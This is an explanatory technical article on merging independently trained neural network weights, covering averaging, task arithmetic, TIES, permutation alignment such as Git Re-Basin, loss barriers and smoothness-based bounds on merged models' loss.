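# Safety and performance guarantees for merging independently trained model weights

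## What is weight merging, and what would a guarantee say?

Weight merging builds one neural network out of several trained ones by doing arithmetic on their weights, usually with no further training. The weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes, and a large language model has billions of them. Listed in a fixed order, they form one long vector, θ. Two networks with the same architecture (the same layers, of the same sizes) have vectors of equal length, so anyone who has both can add, subtract or average them entry by entry. In *Deep Model Merging*, Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) define the general problem as finding a procedure that turns weights θ₁, …, θₙ into a single vector with a low loss. The arithmetic can always be done, but the resulting network may not work well. Khan and colleagues warn that naive averaging, with some exceptions, destroys information held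 in the source models.

Developers usually train a network in two stages. Pretraining on a large, general body of data produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests. Both stages lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on given data. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 0.51 if it is 0.6.

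Loss needs a right answer to compare with. KL divergence compares two models directly, through the probabilities p and q that they give to the possible outputs y:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Suppose a source model refuses some request with probability 0.9, the merged model refuses it with probability 0.6, and each otherwise complies. The KL divergence from source to merged is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Swapping the models gives 0.31, so anyone who quotes a KL divergence has to give its direction.

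The main attraction of merging is that the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. An ensemble, the older way to pool k models, runs all of them on every input and averages their outputs, which takes k times the compute. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different training settings and averaged the weights of a selection of the results. The averaged model reached 81.03% accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, against 80.38% for the best single model and 81.19% for an ensemble. Merging also doesn't require the sources' training data, as Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, so people can build on models that strangers have published. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimates that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public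 ranking of language models, came from merges.

Companies also merge weights. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an in-house corporate language model whose developers found that long training in one domain made it worse at general tasks. They trained three specialist models separately from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and merged them into the production model.

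### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

Plain averaging is the simplest recipe:

θₘ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, works with changes in the weights. Write θ₀ for the base model. The task vector of source i is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, everything that fine-tuning did to the weights. The merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of these vectors:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

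The scaling factor λ can be chosen freely, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on held-out data. Setting λ = 1/n gives the plain average, so averaging is a special case of task arithmetic. A task vector can also be subtracted. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the base model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

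Sums and averages have an obvious weakness. If a weight matters a great deal to one source and hardly moved in the other, averaging halves the change that mattered. If two sources moved a weight in opposite directions, the changes cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method around these two kinds of interference. It has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute size and set the rest to zero. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that the top 20% of entries alone gave performance comparable to keeping everything.
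2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries from all sources. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight.
3. Average what agrees. For each weight, take the mean of only those non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

TIES multiplies the resulting vector by λ and adds it to the base. By default, TIES keeps 20% of the entries and sets λ = 1.

A toy model with three weights makes the differences visible. The last column gives the ordinary Euclidean distance from the base model.

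| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task vector | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Second task vector | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.23 |
| TIES, two largest entries kept, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.07 |

Trimming turns the first vector into (0.8, 0, 0.4) and the second into (0, 0.5, 0.6). Every surviving entry is positive, so the elected sign is positive at every weight, and the means of the surviving entries are 0.8, 0.5 and (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. If 0.8 and −0.5 had both survived at the same weight, their sum of 0.3 would have made the elected sign positive, and TIES would have kept 0.8 and completely discarded the second source's change of −0.5.

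The TIES merge also lies farther from the base than either source does. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a test of merging methods on four specialist models, traces this to the third step, where TIES divides by the number of entries that agree rather than by the number of sources. As a result, TIES behaves like a sum where the vectors do not overlap. This matters for guarantees because many bounds in this field loosen as the weights move farther from the base.

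No merging method is best in every setting. In the tests that Yadav and colleagues ran without any tuning data, TIES beat task arithmetic 72.4% to 60.4% on a small image model but lost to it 69.7% to 73.2% on the text model T5-base. Separate fine-tuned models scored 90.5% and 82.8%, respectively, so every merged model here did worse than the separate models. Other methods refine the average further. For example, Fisher merging gives each weight an importance score and averages accordingly.

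### Two meanings of "independently trained"

Researchers use the phrase "independently trained" for two quite different situations, and a result about one can fail completely in the other.

"Independently trained" more commonly means that several models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, without exchanging data or gradients. Wortsman and colleagues use "fine-tuned independently" in this sense to describe the models they average. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared pretrained start perhaps the most critical condition for a successful merge.

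In the stronger sense, each model starts from its own random weights, and the runs share only the architecture and perhaps the task. The entries of the two weight vectors then need not correspond. The neurons inside a layer have no fixed order, so neuron 12 in one network may do the same job as neuron 407 in the other, and an entry-by-entry average mixes unrelated things. Crisostomi treats merging with and without a shared start as separate families of problem, with different methods for each. Task arithmetic and TIES are methods for models with a shared start, because task vectors presuppose a common base.

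Some well-known merges involve no independence in either sense. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints of a single training run, and reports that such averages consistently beat any one checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that similar averages brought small gains in German along with a trade-off, and that the released model is an unmerged checkpoint. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are the easiest case for merging, so success with them is weak evidence about merging models from different teams.

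### What a guarantee has to specify

Song and Zheng write that a complete theory for predicting which capabilities survive a merge "remains elusive", but partial guarantees exist. Judging them requires some idea of what a full guarantee would contain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a quantitative safety guarantee needs three parts: a specification of acceptable behaviour, a model of the world in which the system acts, and a verifier that establishes how far the system meets the specification in that world. For merging, this means a guarantee must specify the property, the inputs and the degree of certainty, as well as the source models it covers.

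Which merging method performs better can depend on the property measured. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) compares merging methods on several language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching from task arithmetic to TIES raised the average score over six benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.510, but lowered the score on one of them, XSTest, from 0.79 to 0.60. XSTest is a safety benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

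Whether merging preserves performance can also depend on the choice of inputs. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged all 72 of their CLIP models, the result scored 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. On five test sets with unusual images, such as sketches, the same average scored 51.45%, above that model's 47.83%.

The condition on source models is easy to overlook because it often appears among the mathematical assumptions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, assume among other things that the loss is smooth and that the random noise in each training step has limited variance. These assumptions concern how the sources were trained, so a user who downloads a file cannot check them. Someone who planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, had no reason to satisfy them. By contrast,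 Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define a safe update by restricting where the weights may end up, regardless of how they got there. The definition therefore has to hold for every possible new training set, including one that an adversary chose.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest kind is a proof that covers every case. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region T of weight space such that

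for every θ in T: E[ φ(θ, x, y) ] ≤ δ

Here φ scores bad behaviour on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the data, and δ is the most the user will tolerate. In the experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, φ is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.05 means at least 95% accuracy for every weight vector in the region. A merge that lands inside T needs no separate proof. But the guarantee only limits the average over inputs, so a model in T may still get 500 out of 10,000 inputs wrong, and those could be the 500 that matter most. Because nobody has access to the full distribution of data, the researchers estimate the average from a finite sample, which leaves a small probability that the whole statement is false.

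That last step belongs to the next kind of guarantee, a bound that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random and the merged model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to any number of failures. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) samples random directions in which to move a model's weights, rather than random prompts, and uses the bound to support the claim that, for most directions, abilities stay nearly constant up to a certain distance.

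A user can learn little about a particular merge from a bound that holds for most random directions. A merge moves the weights along task vectors, and training selects those directions because they change behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues demonstrated the difference in the GPT-2 experiment above, where adding a random vector of the same magnitude as the task vector left the share of toxic outputs unchanged at 4.8%.

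Li and colleagues prove a bound on the average risk over all the tasks in a merge. To do so, they measure how much the trained weights shift when one training example changes, averaged over the tasks and over random draws of the data. Uniform stability, the older alternative, uses the worst case, so a single odd example can make its bound very large. Averaging gives a more usable bound under weaker assumptions, but it also hides failures on individual tasks. For example, the best merge of eight image models by Ilharco and colleagues kept 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy on average. A guarantee of that average would still hold if seven tasks kept 100% and one kept 29.6%, though nothing suggests that their merge was this uneven.

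The weakest kind, and by far the most common, is a test result. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the best TIES merge kept 76% of the four specialists' gains (interval 63% to 89%), and the plain average kept 52% (interval 38% to 64%). Reporting intervals is good practice, but these describe the uncertainty of one measurement on one set of tasks. The 76% is also the best result from several settings, and picking the best result tends to overstate performance. Wortsman and colleagues use testing to get closer to a guarantee. Their "greedy soup" starts from the best model and adds each further one only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, so the final average is certain to be at least as accurate as the best source model on those images, but not on any others.

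Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of verifying a system on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and check is at level 10. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They object to relying on tests because testers can miss failures. For example, they note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Few results about merged language models come close to level 8.

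### Why "conservative" means safe but possibly too strict

Proofs about neural networks are rarely exact, because exact computation over all possible cases is usually infeasible. Researchers instead compute a simpler approximation that is certain to contain the exact answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the two standard terms for judging such methods. A method is sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. A conservative method is sound but not complete.

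The slack comes from ignoring how quantities are related. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that bounds the two terms separately, as if they were different numbers, gives a range from −1 to 1. That range contains the true value but is much wider than necessary. Verifiers for neural networks lose information in a similar way at every layer, so the set of outputs they compute is larger than the real one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that if this enlarged set meets the specification, the real outputs must meet it too, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

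Suppose a user tolerates an error rate of 5%, a merged model's true rate is 3%, and the best available upper bound on that rate is 8%. A check that compares the bound with the tolerance rejects the model even though it is good enough, so rejection is not evidence that a merge is dangerous. If its assumptions hold, the check never passes a model whose error rate is above 5%. A bound of 100% would still be true, but vacuous, because it excludes no possible error rate.

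A merge is also easy to make safe if it does not have to be useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that an update which changes nothing satisfies their definition whenever the original model does, so they search for the largest region they can certify. A user whose merge falls outside such a region can look for a tighter proof or pull the merge back towards the base model by lowering λ. Lowering λ also reduces ability. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the best TIES merge kept 76% of the specialists' gains at λ = 1.5, but only 36% when λ was cut to 0.5.

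## When can independently trained weights be averaged at all?

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still average to one that computes nothing. The smallest example uses relu, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. The incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1), but the output is still x. The average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

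This is a case of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of n units has n! orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions of a modest network with three hidden layers of 512 units. Training from random weights does not favour one ordering over another, so two separate runs will almost never arrive at the same one.

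The two sources in the example agree on every possible input, so comparing their outputs cannot establish that their average will work.

### Loss barriers

What matters is the loss on the straight line between the two weight vectors, because that is where weighted averages lie. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as the largest gap between the loss on that line and the interpolated losses of the two ends:

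B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α in [0, 1] of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }

In the example, the network at position α outputs (1 − 2α)²·x, which is x at either end, x/4 a quarter of the way along and 0 at the midpoint. If the loss is the squared error and x² averages 1, the losses at these points are 0, 0.56 and 1. The barrier is therefore 1, the same as the loss of a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0.

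Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is approximately zero, and the threshold is a matter of convention. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measures error rates and counts a rise of less than 2 percentage points as approximately zero. It also subtracts the plain mean of the two networks' error rates rather than the value interpolated between them, which gives a different answer when one network is better than the other. Suppose the losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss changes steadily in between. The barrier is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by the plain-mean definition and 0 by Entezari and colleagues'. When the barrier is zero, the loss of the even average is no higher than the mean of the two networks' losses, but it can still be higher than the better network's. In this example it is 0.4, twice the better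 network's loss.

### Runs that share their early training

Frankle and colleagues asked how much two training runs must have in common for the error to stay low on the line between their final weights. They copied an image classifier, trained both copies to the end with the data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points on that line. When the copies started from identical, untrained weights, the error stayed low only for the smallest network, a digit classifier called LeNet. For all the larger networks, it rose to the level of random guessing.

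They then trained a single network for a while before copying it. For ResNet-20, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 set of tiny photographs, 3% of the training run was enough to make the copies connect. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 20%. To test whether later copies connected only because they had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run after the split. The barriers hardly changed, which indicates that the shared early phase determines which region a network ends up in.

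Song and Zheng give the usual explanation for why merging works on models fine-tuned from one base. They argue that pretraining fixes each unit's role and fine-tuning mostly leaves it in place, so entry-by-entry averaging combines weights that play the same role. They also note that such models lie close together, which smoothness bounds require. Merging models from a shared base usually works, but it can fail. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues (2022) in which some fine-tuned models were not linearly connected, and merges from a shared base can also collapse when there are too many sources.

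### Can reordering remove the barrier?

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that even without shared training, if networks are wide enough (have enough units in each layer), the units of nearly all solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds can be reordered so that no barriers remain between the solutions. SGD is the ordinary training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps on random batches of data.

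Before any reordering, the barriers could be large. ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each misclassified under 1% of test images, but pairs of them had a barrier of 0.89 on the training data. The barrier was 0.02 for networks with a single hidden layer, and it grew much larger as layers were added.

Entezari and colleagues' main evidence for the conjecture was indirect. They randomly shuffled the units of one trained network and found that barriers between the shuffled copies resembled barriers between separately trained networks. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the barriers would also be similar if separately trained networks differed in ways that no reordering could fix. A direct test requires finding the reordering, but the search method that Entezari and colleagues tried took days and reduced the barriers only modestly.

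Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth and colleagues, made the search fast. Its main version, weight matching, looks only at the weights. It keeps network A fixed and reorders network B to bring the two weight vectors as close together as possible:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the other layers fixed.
3. Score every pairing of a unit i in A with a unit j in B. The score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
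4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.
5. Reorder B's units in that layer accordingly and move on to another layer. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.
6. Average A with the reordered B.

In the opening example, A's first unit scores (1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = −2 with B's first unit and (1)(1) + (1)(1) = 2 with B's second. The algorithm therefore swaps B's units back, and the average is a working network.

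Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops, since every change raises the total score and there are only finitely many orderings. They also prove that finding the best reordering of all layers jointly is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. The procedure may therefore stop at a mediocre reordering. It took 33 seconds to run on a ResNet-50.

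### How well matching works

On MNIST, matching removed the barrier between separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier between ResNets only when Ainsworth and colleagues made the layers many times wider than normal. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier between two ResNet-50s by 67%, but the merged network classified only 51% of images correctly, while Frankle and colleagues got about 76% from a single ResNet-50. Averaging without matching gave barely 1% accuracy.

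Part of the problem that remains after matching comes from averaging itself, which shrinks the spread of signals that are not perfectly correlated. If two matched units each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of √0.75, or 0.87, and the shrinkage can build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse. The remedy is to rescale the merged network's units until their means and standard deviations match the interpolated values of the source networks, which requires some data but no training.

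Ainsworth and colleagues report failures with narrow networks, networks early in training, digit classifiers trained at an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, a modern image architecture. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that training with large steps leads to solutions that really are different. A failed search doesn't rule out a better ordering, because there are far too many to try them all. But someone who wants to merge two models needs the ordering itself, so a proof that one exists would be of little help.

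Ainsworth and colleagues also built a pair of networks that no reordering of hidden units can connect. The task is to recognise points with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0, and each network has two hidden layers of two units. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B checks them in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but all four possible reorderings leave a barrier because removing it would require moving a unit to a different layer. This example doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only networks that SGD is likely to produce. Connectivity therefore results from ordinary training, and a supplier who sets weights by other means can avoid it.

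### Three or more networks

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that the conjecture had been read in two ways. Weak connectivity allows a different reordering for each pair of networks, while strong connectivity, which is needed to merge three or more, requires each network to have one fixed ordering that connects it to all the others. They conclude that earlier experiments supported only the weak version. In their own tests, barriers among three networks shrank as width increased, which they treat as the first evidence for the strong version.

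Pairwise matchings can contradict each other even when each is the best available. Suppose three networks each have two inputs and two hidden units, with all outgoing weights equal, so that only the directions of the incoming weights matter. The units point at 0° and 180° in network A, 60° and 240° in B, and 120° and 300° in C. Matching by smallest angle pairs A's 0° unit with B's 60° unit, B's 60° unit with C's 120° unit, and C's 120° unit with A's 180° unit, so following the three matchings in turn maps A's 0° unit to its 180° unit instead of back to itself.

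Crisostomi measured this effect on trained networks. He used Git Re-Basin to map a network to a second, then to a third and back to the first. The result lay at a distance of about 41 from where it had started, in a different low-loss region. His own method, C²M³ (cycle-consistent multi-model merging), rules this out by construction. It gives each network a single reordering into a common arrangement, which he calls the universe. With Pᴬ as the permutation matrix that maps from the universe to network A, the matching from B to A is

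Pᴬᴮ = Pᴬ (Pᴮ)ᵀ

A permutation followed by its transpose cancels out, so any cycle multiplies to the identity:

Pᴬᶜ Pᶜᴮ Pᴮᴬ = Pᴬ(Pᶜ)ᵀ Pᶜ(Pᴮ)ᵀ Pᴮ(Pᴬ)ᵀ = I

C²M³ searches for all these reorderings at once, across every layer and every network, then averages the networks in the universe and applies the REPAIR rescaling. The main rival is MergeMany, an extension of Git Re-Basin that repeatedly matches each network to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a weakness in that approach: the mean of networks that are not yet aligned may itself be a bad network, and so a poor target. Crisostomi merged five separately trained networks with each method and measured test accuracy:

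| Networks | Plain average | MergeMany | MergeMany + REPAIR | C²M³ | C²M³ + REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 3% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 50% | 40% | 69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 57% | 11% | 62% |

Consistency by itself adds only one to three points. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from combining it with the rescaling. Even 69% is poor for a ResNet on this task, where Frankle and colleagues' single ResNet-20 reached 91.7%. The theorem behind C²M³ guarantees that the reorderings agree with one another, but it does not guarantee accuracy. In the example with angles, every consistent arrangement leaves at least one pair of matched units 120° apart.

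### What the theorems cover

The proofs concern much simpler networks than the experiments do. Entezari and colleagues prove their conjecture for a fully connected network with one hidden layer at random initialisation, before any training.

Song and Zheng report that Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that if a two-layer network is wide enough, separate SGD runs will very probably end in solutions with almost no barrier between them, once their units are suitably ordered. The argument uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. It treats each hidden unit as a point whose coordinates are its weights, so a layer is a cloud of points. If training draws the units of both networks from roughly the same distribution, wide layers give two dense clouds of nearly the same shape. The most efficient way to move one cloud onto the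 other then pairs each unit with a close neighbour, so averaging the pairs changes little.

"Wide enough" can mean very wide. For points spread over d dimensions, with d at least 3, the typical distance between two sets of n points shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2ᵈ times as many units, which is about a thousand times as many for d = 10 and 10³⁰ times as many for d = 100. Fewer units are needed if the weights vary in only a few directions, but a user would have to establish that for the networks being merged.

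Extra width doesn't always help. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As width increases, the loss barrier that remains after reordering neurons falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. A user cannot tell from these results where on that curve a network of ordinary width lies.

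### Transformers have more symmetries

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, allow many more weight changes that preserve the output than reordering units. Their attention layers calculate how strongly one word should draw on another by multiplying a "query" computed from the first by a "key" computed from the second, and only the product affects the result. In one dimension, a query weight of 2 with a key weight of 0.5 is equivalent to 0.5 with 2, since both products are 1. Averaging the two versions gives 1.25 and 1.25, whose product is 1.56. Reordering cannot fix this mismatch because there is only one unit. In a full attention head, applying any invertible matrix to the queries and undoing it in the keys leaves the product unchanged, so there are infinitely many equivalent versions.

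This example does have a path without a barrier. If the query weight decreases from 2 to 0.5 while the product stays at 1, the weights follow a curve and the function never changes. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves something similar for linear networks, which have no activation function, when their weight matrices are invertible. After suitable reordering, a path of zero loss connects any two perfect solutions. But that path may be curved, so the average of the two solutions' weights, which lies on the straight line between them, may not be on it.

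Khan and colleagues describe an alignment method by Imfeld and colleagues that extends optimal-transport matching to transformers, using soft matches instead of one-to-one pairs. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, cite it and work by Theus and colleagues (2025) as part of a move towards transformers and richer transformations than reordering. However, none of the connectivity theorems above covers a transformer, and most merges of language models avoid the alignment problem by starting from a shared base.

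Bürgin and colleagues instead study networks whose symmetry is broken before training. If designers fix some of each unit's weights at constants that are the same in every run, the units are no longer interchangeable, and separate runs may assign the same role to the same unit. Such networks can sometimes be averaged without any matching. Whether this works depends on the data. For example, if the design cuts a unit off from one pixel but neighbouring pixels always carry the same information, the unit can still compute the same feature, and the symmetry remains on every image the network sees.

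### Connected on which inputs?

The barrier between two networks depends on the data used to measure it. Frankle and colleagues' Inception-v3 networks became connected after 16% of training when measured on test images, but not on the training images at any point they examined. Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation*, trained one network on MNIST and another on rotated copies of the digits, then merged them by weight matching. The merged network's accuracy on the two datasets combined was 98.5% with no rotation, 89.7% at 45° and 70.9% at 90°. They also tried many reorderings at 90° and found that bringing the weights closer did not reliably lower the merged network's loss. They needed data from both tasks to find good reorderings.

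On inputs outside the measured data, connectivity gives no assurance at all. The opening example can be extended to show this. Add a second input, t, which stands for some rare condition, and let both sources compute

f(x, t) = relu(x) − relu(−x) + relu(t) − relu(−t) = x + t

Suppose the two networks list the units for x in the same order and the units for t in opposite orders. On test data where t is always 0, the sources and all their averages output exactly x, so the measured barrier is zero. When t = 1, both sources output x + 1 but their equal-weight average outputs x, so the merge has lost a behaviour that both sources had. Matching units by their activations on the test data would not have prevented this, because the units for t output zero on all of that data.

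## How far can the loss rise between two models, and does a trust region limit it?

Researchers find a loss barrier by running merged networks on data. A proof can limit the barrier in advance from two numbers: the distance between the two weight vectors, and a cap on how quickly the slope of the loss changes between them. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose that between any two points on the line from model A to model B, the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between the points. Such a loss is called β-smooth, and it satisfies

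L(αA + (1 − α)B) ≤ αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B) + (β/2) · α(1 − α) · ‖A − B‖²

The proof starts from a standard lemma, which *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) states for any smooth function. A straight-line prediction of the loss at x′, made from the loss and slope at x, is off by at most (β/2)‖x′ − x‖².

1. Write M for the merged model αA + (1 − α)B. Applying the lemma from M to A gives L(A) ≥ L(M) + ∇L(M)·(A − M) − (β/2)‖A − M‖². The same holds for B.
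2. Multiply the inequality for A by α and the one for B by 1 − α, then add them. The gradient terms cancel, because α(A − M) + (1 − α)(B − M) = 0.
3. A lies (1 − α)‖A − B‖ away from M, and B lies α‖A − B‖ away. The weighted squares of these distances add up to α(1 − α)‖A − B‖², which gives the bound.

Suppose two models have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, with β = 4 and a distance of 0.5 between them. At the midpoint, the interpolated loss is 0.11 and the extra term is 2 · 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.125, so the merged model's loss is at most 0.235. If the distance is 5, the extra term is 12.5. A language model that guesses uniformly among 128,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) has a loss of 11.8, so at this distance the bound is too weak to rule out a merged model that is worse than random guessing.

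Since α(1 − α) is at most 1/4, the barrier is at most β‖A − B‖²/8. The bound is exact for a loss that curves downward at rate β all the way from A to B, so tightening it requires further assumptions.

When the sources specialize in different tasks, it makes more sense to start from the specialist's loss than from the interpolated one. Suppose A is a mathematics model with a loss of 0.10 on mathematics and a gradient of zero. The lemma then gives L(M) ≤ L(A) + (β/2)‖M − A‖². If β = 4 and the merged model M is 0.25 away from A, its loss on mathematics is at most 0.225, however bad the other source is at mathematics. Song and Zheng state a merging bound under these assumptions, a smooth loss and sources with gradients close to zero.

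### Using the curvature in the direction of the merge

The constant β covers the sharpest bend in any direction, but a merge moves in only one. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, uses the curvature in that direction. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so dᵀHd measures how strongly the loss curves along a displacement d. If d is the step from source k to the merged model, then

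L(θₘ) − L(θₖ) ≤ ½ dᵀHd + g‖d‖ + (ρ/6)‖d‖³

Here g is an upper bound on the size of the gradient at the source, which is rarely exactly zero after training, and ρ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes. If the loss is quadratic and the source is at the minimum, the last two terms vanish and the first equals the rise in loss exactly.

Suppose the curvature along d is 0.4, g = 0.02 and ρ = 12. At a distance of 0.25, the three terms are 0.013, 0.005 and 0.031, which add up to 0.049, well below the 0.125 that β = 4 gives. At a distance of 2.5, they are 1.25, 0.05 and 31.25, which add up to 32.55, and the cruder bound is tighter at 12.5. The cubic term is therefore essential to any guarantee about distant models. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) and *USA* (2026), a study of merging for language agents, both give this term only as "of order ‖d‖³", with no constant, so neither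 expansion can be used to compute a numerical limit.

Curvature also changes which task vectors count as compatible. In Moayedikia's example with two weights, adding a second task vector at full strength raises the first task's loss by half the second vector's squared length times the curvature in its direction. If the curvature is 0.1 along the first task vector and 10 orthogonal to it, a second vector of length 1 raises the loss by 0.05 when it points the same way as the first and by 5 when it is orthogonal. The orthogonal pair is worse here, although many researchers treat orthogonal task vectors as safe to add.

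There is little evidence that this helps in practice. Moayedikia's screening procedure for real models sets the unknown constants to zero, so it can rank merges but not certify them. In tests on a transformer, the curvature measure tracked the damage from merging no better than plain distance.

Developers can also try to control the terms during training. Moayedikia proves that a penalty on moving away from the base model bounds the curvature term, and that the bound falls in proportion as the penalty gets stronger. The proof assumes that the base model's curvature statistics dominate those of every task. However, the penalty also makes training stop where its gradient balances that of the task loss, so the task loss gradient at the source is not zero, and with strong penalties the gradient term dominates. Moayedikia's experiments on a small, exactly computable problem confirmed both the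 bound and this side effect.

The same reasoning can prove that a merge does harm. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) shows that if the average curvature μ between two sources is positive and the gradient at one source is at most g, the loss at the midpoint must exceed that source's loss once the sources are more than 4g/μ apart. With g = 0.01 and μ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.1. The paper's training method, TRAP², raises the loss away from the finished model to prevent other people from merging it, so a supplier can partly control its model's curvature.

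### Why nobody knows β for a large network

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), computing it takes many compute-intensive passes through the network, and most studies only do so for models with up to around 10 million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) calls the full calculation infeasible for models with billions of parameters and instead uses a proxy, which it checks on a model with 14 million.

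Even a good measurement is only an estimate. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a search for the largest value of a related curvature measure from several starting points. The results were stable, but the paper notes that this does not prove the search found the maximum. A search that misses the sharpest direction gives a value that is too low, which is unsafe because it could understate how far the loss can rise.

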